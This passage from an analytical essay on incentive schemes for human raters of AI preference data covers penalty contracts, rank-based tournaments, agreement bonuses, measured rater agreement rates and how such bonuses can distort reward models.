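
Experiments on penalties mostly vary the wording of a contract. *Your Loss Is My Gain* (2014) compares contracts that pay the same amounts but describe them either as a bonus for success or as a penalty for failure. Workers were 25 per cent more likely to accept the penalty version and performed 0.2 standard deviations better under it. There was no sign that it attracted better or worse workers. This is some evidence that the word "penalty" doesn't deter workers. But sorting in Witkowski and colleagues' model depends on real losses for poor judges, and these contracts differed only in wording.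 However, *Employee incentives*, a review of bonus and penalty contracts, reports that employees see penalty contracts as more unfair and controlling, that firms rarely use them, and that there is some evidence that emphasising losses leads to more cheating.

For preference pairs, the complaint about unfairness would be justified, because the penalty also penalises raters who honestly disagree. If 70 per cent of careful readers prefer the first answer, a rater who spends 30 cents' worth of effort and decides the second is better loses 25 cents on average for reporting that preference.

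### Paying by rank

Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, look for strong incentives that never leave a rater owing money. Their example shows why this is difficult. Full effort costs a rater 10 dollars and earns her an average score of 10, while 90 per cent effort costs 9 dollars and earns 9.9. The last tenth of a point has to be worth a dollar, so a requester who pays in proportion to the score must offer 10 dollars per point. The rater then receives 100 dollars for 10 dollars' worth of effort. Deducting 90 dollars from everyone would fix the average, but the score can fall to zero, and an unlucky rater would owe 90 dollars. (The paper deducts 9.9 points, or 99 dollars, which would leave the average rater with 1 dollar instead of 10.)

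Their solution is a tournament. The requester scores each rater over a batch of items, ranks the raters by score and pays them according to rank, with no payment below zero.

Suppose 52 raters judge 100 pairs each, all with Ana's accuracy of 80 per cent and effort cost of 30 cents a pair. The 26 raters with the most matches receive 65 dollars each, and the others receive nothing. If everyone reads every pair, each rater has an even chance of a prize and expects 32.50 dollars for 30 dollars' worth of effort. A careful rater matches on about 68 pairs, which is roughly the number needed for a prize. If Ana clicks at random on ten pairs, she can expect 66.2 matches, and her chance of a prize falls to about 35 per cent. She saves 3 dollars of effort but loses about 9.60 dollars in expected prize money.

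Under the peer rule with a 167-cent bonus, the same ten clicks would cost her only 3 dollars, and the requester would pay each rater about 113 dollars. The tournament costs the requester less because one or two matches can decide whether a typical rater gets 65 dollars or nothing.

The number of prizes affects how much the requester has to pay. In another of Zhang and Schoenebeck's examples, a single prize of 80 dollars leads ten raters to put in 10 dollars' worth of effort each, but each expects to win only 8 dollars, so nobody should enter. A bigger prize would make them work harder than the requester wants. She can instead pay several raters equally, which in the paper's model can bring total pay down to the raters' total effort cost, the least they would accept. If raters are averse to losses, the best scheme gives the winner an extra reward, pays a middle group exactly their effort cost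 and gives the rest nothing. If they are averse to risk, the prizes fall gradually with rank.

Tournaments can also reward dishonest answers, because a strategy that lowers a rater's average score may still improve her chance of first place if it makes her score more variable. Zhang and Schoenebeck add random noise to everyone's score, which makes the extra variability less useful. Their proof covers only tournaments with a single prize. In their simulations, noise with five times the standard deviation of the original scores was enough in many cases. In the example with 52 raters, that much noise would raise the necessary prize to about 110 dollars, or 55 dollars per rater, which is still half the price of the peer rule.

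For plain output agreement, the noise may be unnecessary. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* shows that if a rater's honest answer is always the one her co-worker is most likely to give, honesty gives her the best chance of reaching any given number of matches, so it is her best strategy whatever her attitude to risk. This condition fails for pairs where the longer response is nearly always better. For these, the paper proposes fixing in advance how many of a rater's answers count as "longer" when the requester calculates her score. If the number is 50 and she chose the longer response 60 times, the requester flips ten of those choices at random, so over-reporting "longer" gains her nothing. The requester can still train the reward model on her original choices.

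Zhang and Schoenebeck tested tournaments on 52 simulated raters who each judged 100 of 1,000 items. They took the error rates from real judgements of chemical compounds and tweet sentiment. Proportional pay was much more expensive at almost every level of effort. For scores with no lower limit, it cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as the raters' effort. Tournaments stayed close to the minimum over a wide range of effort levels, even with the added noise. The exception was one family of scoring methods that needed a lot of noise.

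The simulations also compared scoring methods by their sensitivity, which is how fast a rater's expected score rises with her effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. At 60 per cent effort and above, output agreement was the most sensitive of the peer-prediction methods. Zhang and Schoenebeck recommend it for its simplicity if honesty isn't the main concern, and suggest spot checks if the requester is aiming for low effort. These results assume that raters behave as the model predicts, and Zhang and Schoenebeck tested only a limited set of dishonest strategies, in which raters sometimes replace one answer with another. If all the raters chose the longer answer without reading anything, they would tie for first place and share the prizes.

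The raters in the model are also identical, an assumption that Witkowski and colleagues drop. In the example with 52 raters, someone who is right only 70 per cent of the time would have about an 11 per cent chance of a prize if she read everything. She would expect 7 dollars for 30 dollars' worth of effort, so she shouldn't try. *Crowdsearch* (2023) describes a similar result by Ghosh and Kleinberg that high-quality contestants enter contests in general and low-quality ones stay out. A weak rater could still click at random, but she would expect only about a cent for the whole batch. If half the crowd gave up, however, the other half could win all 26 prizes with less than full effort. The requester therefore needs a rough idea of how many good raters she has before deciding how many prizes to offer.

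## What does an agreement bonus cost on preference data?

The 167-cent bonus for Ana and Ben rested on an assumed accuracy of 80 per cent. Accuracy often has no clear meaning for preference data, but the requester doesn't need it. She can give some pairs to two careful raters, count how often they agree, and calculate the bonus from that figure alone.

### From agreement rate to bonus

When Ben reads carefully, Ana matches him half the time by tossing a coin and at the agreement rate $a$ by reading carefully too. Reading therefore raises her expected bonus by $B(a - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which has to cover her effort even on the pair that takes the most work. Full effort requires

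$$B \ge \frac{c_{\max}}{a - \frac{1}{2}}.$$

Liu and Chen's equilibrium model gives the same bonus when raters who don't read do no better than chance, but the version here doesn't require a correct answer. If a share $p$ of the population prefers one response in a pair, two careful raters agree on that pair with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and $a$ is the average of this probability over all pairs. When a pair splits the population evenly, reading doesn't improve Ana's chance of a match, so her bonuses from the clear pairs have to cover her effort on the close ones. If she can spot a close pair at a glance, she will skip reading it.

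Liu and colleagues find that a rater whose labels are checked by an expert matches the expert with probability $(1 + \bar{c}\eta)/2$, where $\eta$ is the share of items the rater reads carefully and $\bar{c}$ measures how closely the rater's and expert's preferences align. At $\eta = 0$ this is again one half. If the expert is another careful rater, $\bar{c}$ equals $2a - 1$.

A careful rater collects the bonus with probability $a$, so the requester expects to pay $aB$ per label. At the smallest sufficient bonus, this equals $c_{\max} + B/2$, where $B/2$ is what a rater would expect to earn by tossing a coin. The table gives the amounts as multiples of the highest effort cost, and in dollars if that cost is 90 cents, as in the earlier example.

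| Agreement rate | Smallest bonus | Expected payment per label | Part that a guesser would also collect | Expected payment in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 7.69 | 4.85 | 3.85 | 4.36 |
| 73% | 4.35 | 3.17 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.03 |

The cost rises steeply as agreement falls toward 50 per cent. A drop from 90 to 73 per cent adds 83 cents to the expected payment, and a further drop to 63 per cent adds another $1.50. At 55 per cent, the bonus would be 20 times the highest effort cost.

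The $a$ in the formula is the agreement rate between careful raters, which may differ from the rate a requester measures. If raters read only a share $e$ of their pairs and guess on the rest, they agree with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + e^2(a - \tfrac{1}{2})$. For example, if raters who read 80 per cent of pairs agree on 63 per cent, careful raters would agree on about 70 per cent, and a bonus of 4.9 times the highest cost would be enough instead of 7.7. Shared habits, such as always choosing the longer answer, raise the measured rate and make the calculated bonus too small. If these habits made raters agree on every pair, the formula would give a bonus of only twice the highest cost.

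### How often do human raters agree?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 range from 56 per cent to about 80 per cent. They come from different tasks, and some can't be used directly in the formula.

The data most like ordinary reward-model data comes from Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They recruited 16 experts, all with at least a master's degree, to compare long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs and chose the report they preferred overall. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 per cent of the time, which gives a bonus of 4.7 times the highest effort cost. Random pairs of reports would probably have produced more agreement, because the researchers had removed the weak reports and kept only the two best for each question.

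Lv and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts chance agreement and rescales the rest so that perfect agreement equals 1. With two answers that raters choose equally often, chance agreement is one half and kappa is $2a - 1$, so the smallest sufficient bonus is $2c_{\max}/\kappa$. The experts' kappa was 0.428 overall and ranged by topic from 0.503 for law and regulation to 0.348 for the arts. If both reports win about equally often in each topic, the requester needs a bonus of 4.0 times the highest cost for legal questions and 5.7 times for the arts. A single bonus for all topics would either overpay for legal questions or leave some of the arts reports unread.

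Professionals agreed about as often in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. People who worked in the relevant occupation compared work by AI models with work by a human professional, without being told which was which. Their agreement was 70.8 per cent, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. If a requester paid half a bonus in such cases and a fifth of all judgements were ties, a rater who always clicked "tie" would score 60 per cent without reading. The bonus needed to make reading worthwhile would then rise from 4.8 to 9.3 times the highest cost of reading.

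The comparisons in *GDPval* took over an hour each on average. If a professional's time is worth 60 dollars an hour and no comparison takes more than an hour, a bonus that only has to make careful rating pay better than tossing a coin would be 288 dollars, with an expected payment of 204 dollars per label. Patwardhan and colleagues collected these judgements to evaluate models, so they needed far fewer than are needed to train a reward model.

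Two studies found much less agreement. One, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive. Even those who passed both attention checks agreed only 56.0 per cent of the time, so the bonus would have to be 16.7 times the highest effort cost. The reported chance-corrected agreement of 0.118 is about what that rate would give for a two-way choice without ties.

*ReFigBench* (2026) had people compare AI systems' attempts to rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. Annotators agreed on 59.1 per cent of the 154 pairs that more than one of them judged. With so few pairs, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 51 to 67 per cent, which corresponds to a bonus between 6 and 75 times the highest cost.

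Ties make the 59.1 per cent figure even harder to use. About 30 per cent of all judgements in *ReFigBench* expressed no decisive preference. If the figure covers only decisive choices, the best estimate of the bonus is 11 times the highest cost. If a tie counted as a third possible answer, and the other two were equally common, a rater who always gave the same answer would match at most 35 per cent of the time, and a bonus of 4.1 times the highest cost would be enough. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters gave one of three labels to each of 400 pairs of dementia-care replies, with a kappa of 0.52. That kappa isn't enough to determine a bonus either, because the bonus also depends on how common ties are. It would be 2.9 times the highest cost if the labels were equally common and 3.7 times if only a tenth were ties.

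At the high end, three doctoral students in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 pairs, after the researchers excluded some samples from the calculation. At that rate, the bonus is about 3.3 times the highest cost. *TaP* puts the usual range in earlier work at 60 to 75 per cent, citing 2022 papers by Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6 per cent for InstructGPT, near the top of this range.

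| Source | Raters | Ties | Agreement | Bonus as a multiple of the highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | People who passed two attention checks | Apparently none | 56.0% | 16.7 |
| *ReFigBench* | Annotators with 154 pairs in common | Allowed | 59.1% | 11.0, or 4.1 if a tie is a third answer |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals in the relevant occupation | Allowed, count as half | 70.8% | 4.8, or more if raters can always click "tie" |
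| Lv and colleagues | 16 experts with at least a master's degree | None | 71.4% | 4.7 |
| *TaP* | Three doctoral students | Some samples excluded | About 80% | 3.3 |

Much of the variation may come from the choice of pairs. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that human annotators agreed less when the compared systems were close in quality, and substantially more when they compared only three clearly different ones. In *GDPval*, agreement was highest for the less capable models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. A laboratory that compares two answers from the same strong model should therefore budget for a higher bonus. It could lower the bonus by choosing pairs with an obvious winner, but Lv and colleagues avoided such pairs because a model learns less from them.

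Some widely used datasets report much higher agreement because their makers selected for it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected more than 40,000 pairs for NVIDIA. Three to five raters judged each pair on a six-step scale without a tie option. The team kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Agreement among the remaining labels was 0.890 on a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight. If five raters chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three labels that agree most would produce perfect agreement from random choices. A six-step scale leaves more room for disagreement, but a requester still can't use the filtered figure to predict how often two raters will match.

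*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports weighted kappas for two less filtered datasets. The kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, in which four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. For HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, the paper derived preferences from the raters' separate scores for the two answers and found a kappa of 0.389. This analysis used about 12,000 pairs, more than the 10,681 in the published dataset, so it probably included some that NVIDIA had filtered out. Weighted kappas can't go into the bonus formula either, because they count a near miss on the scale as partial agreement.

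### Paying for a second label

An agreement bonus requires at least two labels on the same pair, and many developers buy only one. The MultiPref dataset has four labels per pair, but *ResponseRank* (2025) trained on one randomly chosen label for each pair "to simulate typical RLHF data collection" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a dataset in which most comparisons had only one rater each.

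A requester who can afford 10,000 labels can have 10,000 pairs judged once or 5,000 judged twice. The second label on a pair still adds information, because careful raters can disagree. Suppose she wants to know how often raters prefer the longer answer, and they prefer it about half the time. If two careful raters agree at rate $a$, the correlation between their labels on the same pair is $2a - 1$, so a pair judged twice is worth $1/a$ pairs judged once. At an agreement rate of 73 per cent, her 5,000 pairs are worth about 6,850 pairs judged once, nearly a third fewer than the 10,000 she could have bought.

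The double-labelled pairs are worth only 5,560 single-labelled pairs at 90 per cent agreement, and 7,940 at 63 per cent. High agreement makes the bonus cheap but the second label nearly redundant, while low agreement does the reverse. The loss is harder to predict for a reward model because it depends on how much the model can learn from one pair about another.

The requester can avoid most of this loss by duplicating only some pairs, provided raters can't tell which ones. Suppose a tenth of the pairs that Ana sees also go to a co-worker, and only those can earn a bonus. When she decides whether to read a pair, there is one chance in ten that a match will count. The bonus must therefore be ten times as large to give her the same incentive:

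$$0.1 \times 10B \times \left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = B\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The rater's expected bonus pay stays the same, because she earns a bonus one-tenth as often but each bonus is ten times as large. The requester gets labels for only 50 fewer different pairs per 1,000 labels, since 100 of the labels cover 50 pairs twice. If the requester instead duplicates a tenth of all the different pairs, 18 per cent of the labels share a pair with another label, and the bonus needs to be only 5.5 times as large.

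Pay becomes much less predictable, however, when the requester duplicates fewer pairs. Suppose Ana rates 100 pairs that each cost her 30 cents of effort, and her agreement rate is 73 per cent. If every pair is duplicated, the bonus is 1.30 dollars per match, and she expects 95 dollars with a standard deviation of 5.80 dollars. If exactly ten pairs are duplicated, the bonus is 13.04 dollars per match, and she expects the same total with a standard deviation of 18.30 dollars. About one careful rater in ten would then match on five pairs or fewer and earn no more than a guesser does on average. The requester should fix the number of duplicates in advance. If she decides by chance for each pair, some raters get more duplicates than others, and the standard deviation rises to 34 dollars.

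If raters cared only about their average pay, a single checked item would be enough, as Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. Ana would have one duplicated pair in 100, and a 130-dollar bonus would depend on it. Their model assumes that raters dislike risk, which seems more realistic, and such raters would want extra pay to accept that gamble.

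The form of the payment also affects how quickly more checks reduce the cost of risk. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model expert and repeat checks and compare the requester's payoff with what she could get if she observed quality directly. If pay rises in proportion to the share of checked items that pass, the gap shrinks roughly as $1/n$ for $n$ checked items. With a single bonus for passing an overall test, it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. The result is for one rater and doesn't include co-workers who choose their own effort, but it is a reason to pay for each match on the duplicates instead of offering one large prize for reaching a target.

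### What laboratories and labelling firms document

Developers and their contractors do use agreement to control quality, mostly after the raters have done the work.

*HelpSteer3-Preference*, the original HelpSteer and *GDPval* chose raters mainly by credentials and tests. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, science raters needed a relevant degree, programming raters needed work experience, and multilingual raters needed to be fluent in the language they rated. Wang and colleagues report that the original HelpSteer project admitted only people who had passed a training course and preliminary assignments. The *GDPval* experts had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. None of these requirements measures how often a candidate agrees with other raters.

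Agreement plays a larger part in filtering the data. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each answer and added two more if the first three differed widely on how helpful it was. Answers averaged 3.41 raters, so about a fifth must have needed the extra two. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most, then removed about 10 per cent of the samples because the raters still disagreed too much. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and quality checks, and to 0.791 after the final filter. Together, the researchers and their contractor, Scale AI, excluded about half of all annotations.

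Discarding half the labels doubles the cost of each remaining label. It gives raters a reason to read the responses only if they lose pay for discarded labels or expect to lose future work.

*HelpSteer2* comes close to documenting the second possibility. Scale AI removed annotations from people it considered "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement with others. This doesn't show whether those people stayed on the project or were paid. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* team mentions filtering out under-performing annotators but doesn't say how it measured performance. The golden-questions paper by Liu and colleagues quotes a Reddit user who had worked on the labelling platform Outlier and wrote about cheaters complaining that they "got kicked off and didn't get paid". The post is one person's account and doesn't mention agreement.

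Threatening to drop raters for low agreement works much like a bonus. Suppose a firm compares 100 of Ana's labels with her co-workers' and drops her if fewer than 60 match. A careful rater who agrees with co-workers 73 per cent of the time almost always passes, while one who guesses fails 97 per cent of the time. Guessing saves Ana 30 dollars of effort, so she should read the pairs if keeping the job is worth more than about 31 dollars to her. But if she guessed on only a fifth of them, she would save 6 dollars and still pass about 97 per cent of the time, so the job would have to be worth more than 200 dollars to deter her. The threat therefore gets rid of constant guessers cheaply but does little about raters who guess occasionally.

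The descriptions of these datasets mention no bonus for matching a co-worker. The *GDPval* paper says only that experts were "well compensated". The golden-questions paper says current practice relies on an honour code or on "cumbersome expert-based checking", and *How Humans Help LLMs* describes expert checks as the natural main method of quality control. Contractors such as Scale AI recruit and manage many of the raters, so their pay rules could include an agreement bonus that papers about the data don't mention.

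## What goes wrong when raters legitimately prefer different answers?

The bonus formula for preference data assumes that raters report the answer they prefer. Plain output agreement rewards them for doing so only if each rater, after judging the pair, thinks a co-worker is most likely to give the same answer. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, call such beliefs "self-dominating". They find the condition reasonable when everyone observes the same thing, such as the number of customers in a restaurant at a given time, but often too strong otherwise. A customer who dislikes a product with an excellent reputation may decide that he got a bad one and still expect most other buyers to be satisfied.

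### When tastes differ and honesty still pays

Differing tastes need not break this condition. Suppose Ana has no idea how the population splits on a pair, so that every population share $p$ from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely to her. She reads both answers and prefers the first. Her preference is itself a draw from the population, which makes high shares more likely than low ones:

$$E[p \mid \text{Ana prefers the first}] = \frac{\int_0^1 p^2\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

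She expects to match 67 per cent of the time if she is honest and 33 per cent if she is not. The same reasoning works for any belief that treats the two answers alike, unless she is certain of an even split. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that the condition is demanding in general but natural when raters compare items they had no reason to rank beforehand.

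Paying for agreement can reward Ana for lying when she already expects to be in the minority. She may like short answers and know that most people don't. Her belief about the share of raters who prefer the longer answer can be described by a Beta(8,2) distribution, which has a mean of 80 per cent and carries about as much weight as seeing ten earlier raters, eight of whom chose the longer answer. When she reads the pair and prefers the shorter answer, she counts her own preference as one more observation, and her belief becomes Beta(8,3). She still expects 8/11 of raters, or 73 per cent, to prefer the longer answer. With a bonus of 200 cents, an honest click earns her 55 cents on average and a dishonest one 145. The majority rule makes honesty even less attractive, because an honest click would match the majority of three co-workers only 20 per cent of the time.

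How firmly she holds the belief matters as much as its mean. If her 80 per cent estimate had only the weight of a single rater's answer, as in a Beta(0.8, 0.2) distribution, preferring the shorter answer herself would lead her to expect 60 per cent of raters to agree with her, and she would expect to earn more by answering honestly. Someone with that distribution thinks nearly everyone will agree but isn't sure on which answer, so she learns a lot from her own reaction. This is plausible if one answer may contain an arithmetic error, but much less plausible if raters just differ in the length they prefer.

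The false-consensus effect, a tendency to mistake one's own opinion for the majority's, might help a requester. Lehmann mentions it as an exception to his view that output agreement is a disguised guessing game. Ana would then answer honestly because she wrongly believed that most raters agreed with her. She might soon correct that mistake if she could see which of her answers earned a bonus.

A larger bonus doesn't solve the problem. In the Beta(8,2) example, a rater who reads every pair and reports honestly matches an honest co-worker 71 per cent of the time, while one who always clicks on the longer answer without reading either matches 80 per cent of the time.

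### Weak preferences give way first

Raters also know how strongly they prefer an answer, but they report only which one they prefer. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* shows how this can lead raters who are paid for agreement to ignore their own impressions. In its main example, each rater's impression of an item is the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part that is hers alone, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The requester asks raters to report "high" if their impression exceeds 0.1. A rater with an impression of 0.11 thinks there is only a 48 per cent chance that her co-worker's is above 0.1, so she reports "low" to match. When raters just above the threshold do this, the effective threshold rises, perhaps to 0.13, and raters just above the new threshold have the same reason to report "low". It rises again, perhaps to 0.16, and eventually everyone reports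 "low" whatever they see. Only a threshold of exactly zero would stay where it is, and even a tiny disturbance would start it moving.

For preference pairs, the intended cutoff is zero, because a rater should choose the longer answer if she finds it better by any margin. But raters may prefer longer answers on average. If they do so by half a unit in this model, anyone who prefers the shorter answer by less than half a unit can expect to earn more by choosing the longer one. Once all of these raters do so, the same is true of anyone who prefers the shorter answer by less than 1.5 units. Shorter answers would win 36 per cent of comparisons if raters answered honestly, 24 per cent after the first adjustment and 8 per cent after the second.

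The paper finds that the Dasgupta–Ghosh score, which subtracts the agreement expected from raters' general answering habits, can make informative reporting stable, but the requester often can't choose where raters settle on drawing the line between one answer and the other.

### Contested pairs and effort

Raters who are perfectly willing to be honest may still have no reason to read. With a population share of $p$, reading a pair instead of tossing a coin adds

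$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

to a rater's chance of matching a careful, honest co-worker. Because of the square, a split half as far from even gives a quarter of the incentive. The table shows the bonus that would cover 30 cents of effort if a rater knew how divided the population was but not which answer it favoured.

| Split of the population | Added chance of a match | Smallest bonus |
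|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.32 | $0.94 |
| 80/20 | 0.18 | $1.67 |
| 70/30 | 0.08 | $3.75 |
| 60/40 | 0.02 | $15.00 |
| 50/50 | 0 | none is enough |

If half the pairs split raters 90/10, half split them 60/40, and raters can't tell which is which without reading, then reading raises the chance of agreement by 0.17 on average, and a bonus of $1.76 is enough to get every pair read. But if Ana can see at a glance that a pair is a matter of taste, she skips it, because reading it would take 30 cents' worth of effort and raise her expected bonus by only 3.5 cents. The requester then gets random answers on the contested pairs and overpays for the clear ones, for which a 94-cent bonus would have been enough.

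Raters can probably spot many such pairs. *Diverging Preferences* includes a request for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", answered with two nonsense poems. Raters can guess that opinions will differ without finishing either poem. The requester could offer a higher bonus for pairs like this, but at a 60/40 split she would expect to pay $7.80 per label.

For some pairs, raters can also tell which answer most people will prefer. A rater who picks that answer matches a careful co-worker with probability $p$, the share of people who prefer it. This is a higher match rate than honest reading gives at every split except 50/50 and 100/0. On a 90/10 pair, picking the majority answer produces a match 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for honest reading.

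### What the reward model learns

Both kinds of behaviour change the scores. If 70 per cent of the population prefers the first answer, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$ = 0.85 points. If half of the minority report the majority's answer, the data show 85 per cent preferring the first answer, and its lead becomes 1.73. If raters answer at random instead of judging the pair, the lead shrinks to zero. So a bonus can exaggerate the preferences that raters find easy to predict and erase others. The exaggeration is greatest, in relative terms, where the population is most divided.

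| True split | True score gap | Gap if half the minority misreport | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 1.3 times |
| 80/20 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 1.6 times |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 1.73 | 2.0 times |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 3.4 times |

A larger gap between two answers' scores can do harm even when the same answer wins, because reward models weigh different qualities against each other. Suppose a popular style is worth 0.85 points and a correct calculation is worth 1.39, because 80 per cent of careful raters prefer the correct one. A correct answer in the unpopular style then outscores a wrong answer in the popular style. If raters are paid a bonus for agreement, those who miss an error still report honestly, because they don't know they are in the minority, and correctness stays at 1.39 points. Raters with an unusual taste in style often do know, and if half of them conform, the popular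 style is worth 1.73 points and the wrong answer scores higher.

When raters' preferences on a pair of answers split 70/30, two honest raters agree 58 per cent of the time. If half of the minority conforms to the majority view, agreement rises to 74.5 per cent, and a requester who treats agreement as a sign of quality will conclude that the bonus has worked.

Majority voting exaggerates the gap between two answers even when every rater is honest. If 70 per cent of raters prefer the first answer, a majority of three raters will prefer it 78 per cent of the time, so training on majority labels increases the gap in log-odds from 0.85 to 1.29. If half of the raters who prefer the second answer also report preferring the first, the gap rises to 2.74.

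Keeping every honest label doesn't solve this either. *Diverging Preferences* trained some standard reward models on majority labels and others on all individual labels. Both kinds gave similar score differences to pairs that divided raters and pairs on which raters agreed. The paper's alternative, which predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, was better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The probability of ranking a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed one rose by 0.16. But such a model can only learn disagreement that raters report, and an agreement bonus pays them to hide it.

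### Where disagreement comes from

How serious these problems are depends on how much of the disagreement is legitimate, which can't be determined from the agreement rate alone. An experiment in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses two labellers, Alice and Bob, who judge answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset by their correctness, coherence, complexity and length. Bob weighs these qualities differently from Alice, and his choices match hers 73 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate at which the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other. Two raters with much more similar tastes, who would agree on 90 per cent of pairs if they read them all, would also agree on 73 per cent if each read only about three quarters and guessed on the rest. A bonus for agreement might help with these raters, but it could only harm the data from raters like Alice and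 Bob.

*Diverging Preferences* looked for causes of disagreement in the texts. In 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one of them expressed more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted possible reasons for the disagreement, often several for one pair.

| Apparent reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
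|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Answer against refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Claimed inability to do the task | 4% | 4% |

The paper concludes that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not rater error. The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because researchers can't detect a rater's carelessness from the text of the answers. If a rater clicks at random on a pair whose answers differ in length, a researcher who sees only the texts and the labels will probably attribute the disagreement to length. The table does show that the answers in many disputed pairs differed in ways that careful raters could disagree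 about.

Comparing a rater's scores with her own earlier ones is a better test, since a stable difference in values between raters can't make one of them contradict herself. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, made this comparison in two datasets where people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of these cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure for similar prompts was 36 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

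Ghafouri and colleagues call inconsistency a routine feature of the typical rater because the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their own repeats. The overall inconsistency rate was 20 per cent, so raters with many repeats must have been much more consistent than raters with few.

The researchers then classified 44 PRISM cases in which a rater scored two identical items at least 15 points apart. In 25, they judged that the rater had no real opinion. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Four cases looked like misreadings or confusion about the task, and only one looked like a real but unsettled view. Since the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions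 don't show how often raters lack a real opinion in the data as a whole.

The two datasets contain scores for single items, and raters may be more consistent when choosing between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably rest on stable preferences. For the rest, a bonus could make matters worse. A rater with no opinion has no reason to depart from the answer she thinks others will give, so the requester would be paying for agreement among raters who have no preferences.

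Consistency checks can't detect raters who read the instructions differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third, and each can apply her own reading consistently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that annotation conditions change a rater's state as she works and systematically distort her labels. If tiredness made everyone favour short answers late in the day, raters would agree more often and earn the bonus for it.

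Disagreements between raters call for different remedies depending on their cause. More careful work helps when a rater was careless, a clearer prompt helps when the prompt was ambiguous, and better instructions help when raters read "helpful" differently. When raters have different values, the requester may want to record the disagreement. In all four cases, an agreement bonus reduces the pay of the rater who disagrees.

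### More than one acceptable answer

Forcing a choice can also create disagreement. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark AI answers as acceptable or not, with three answers to each of 107 prompts and three raters per prompt. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two of the answers were each acceptable to two or more raters. The paper gives the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Some would say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

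The 79 per cent doesn't show that the participants had different perspectives, however. They accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65 per cent. If each participant had accepted answers at random at that rate, 80 per cent of the prompts would have had more than one majority-approved answer. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different perspectives, since some appealed to coherent local or cultural considerations. For a requester, the high acceptance rate matters more than its cause, because if she makes raters choose between two answers that both seem fine, many of the pairs will be close to 50/50, and a bonus for agreement gives raters no reason to read those answers.

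### Whose preferences are in the minority?

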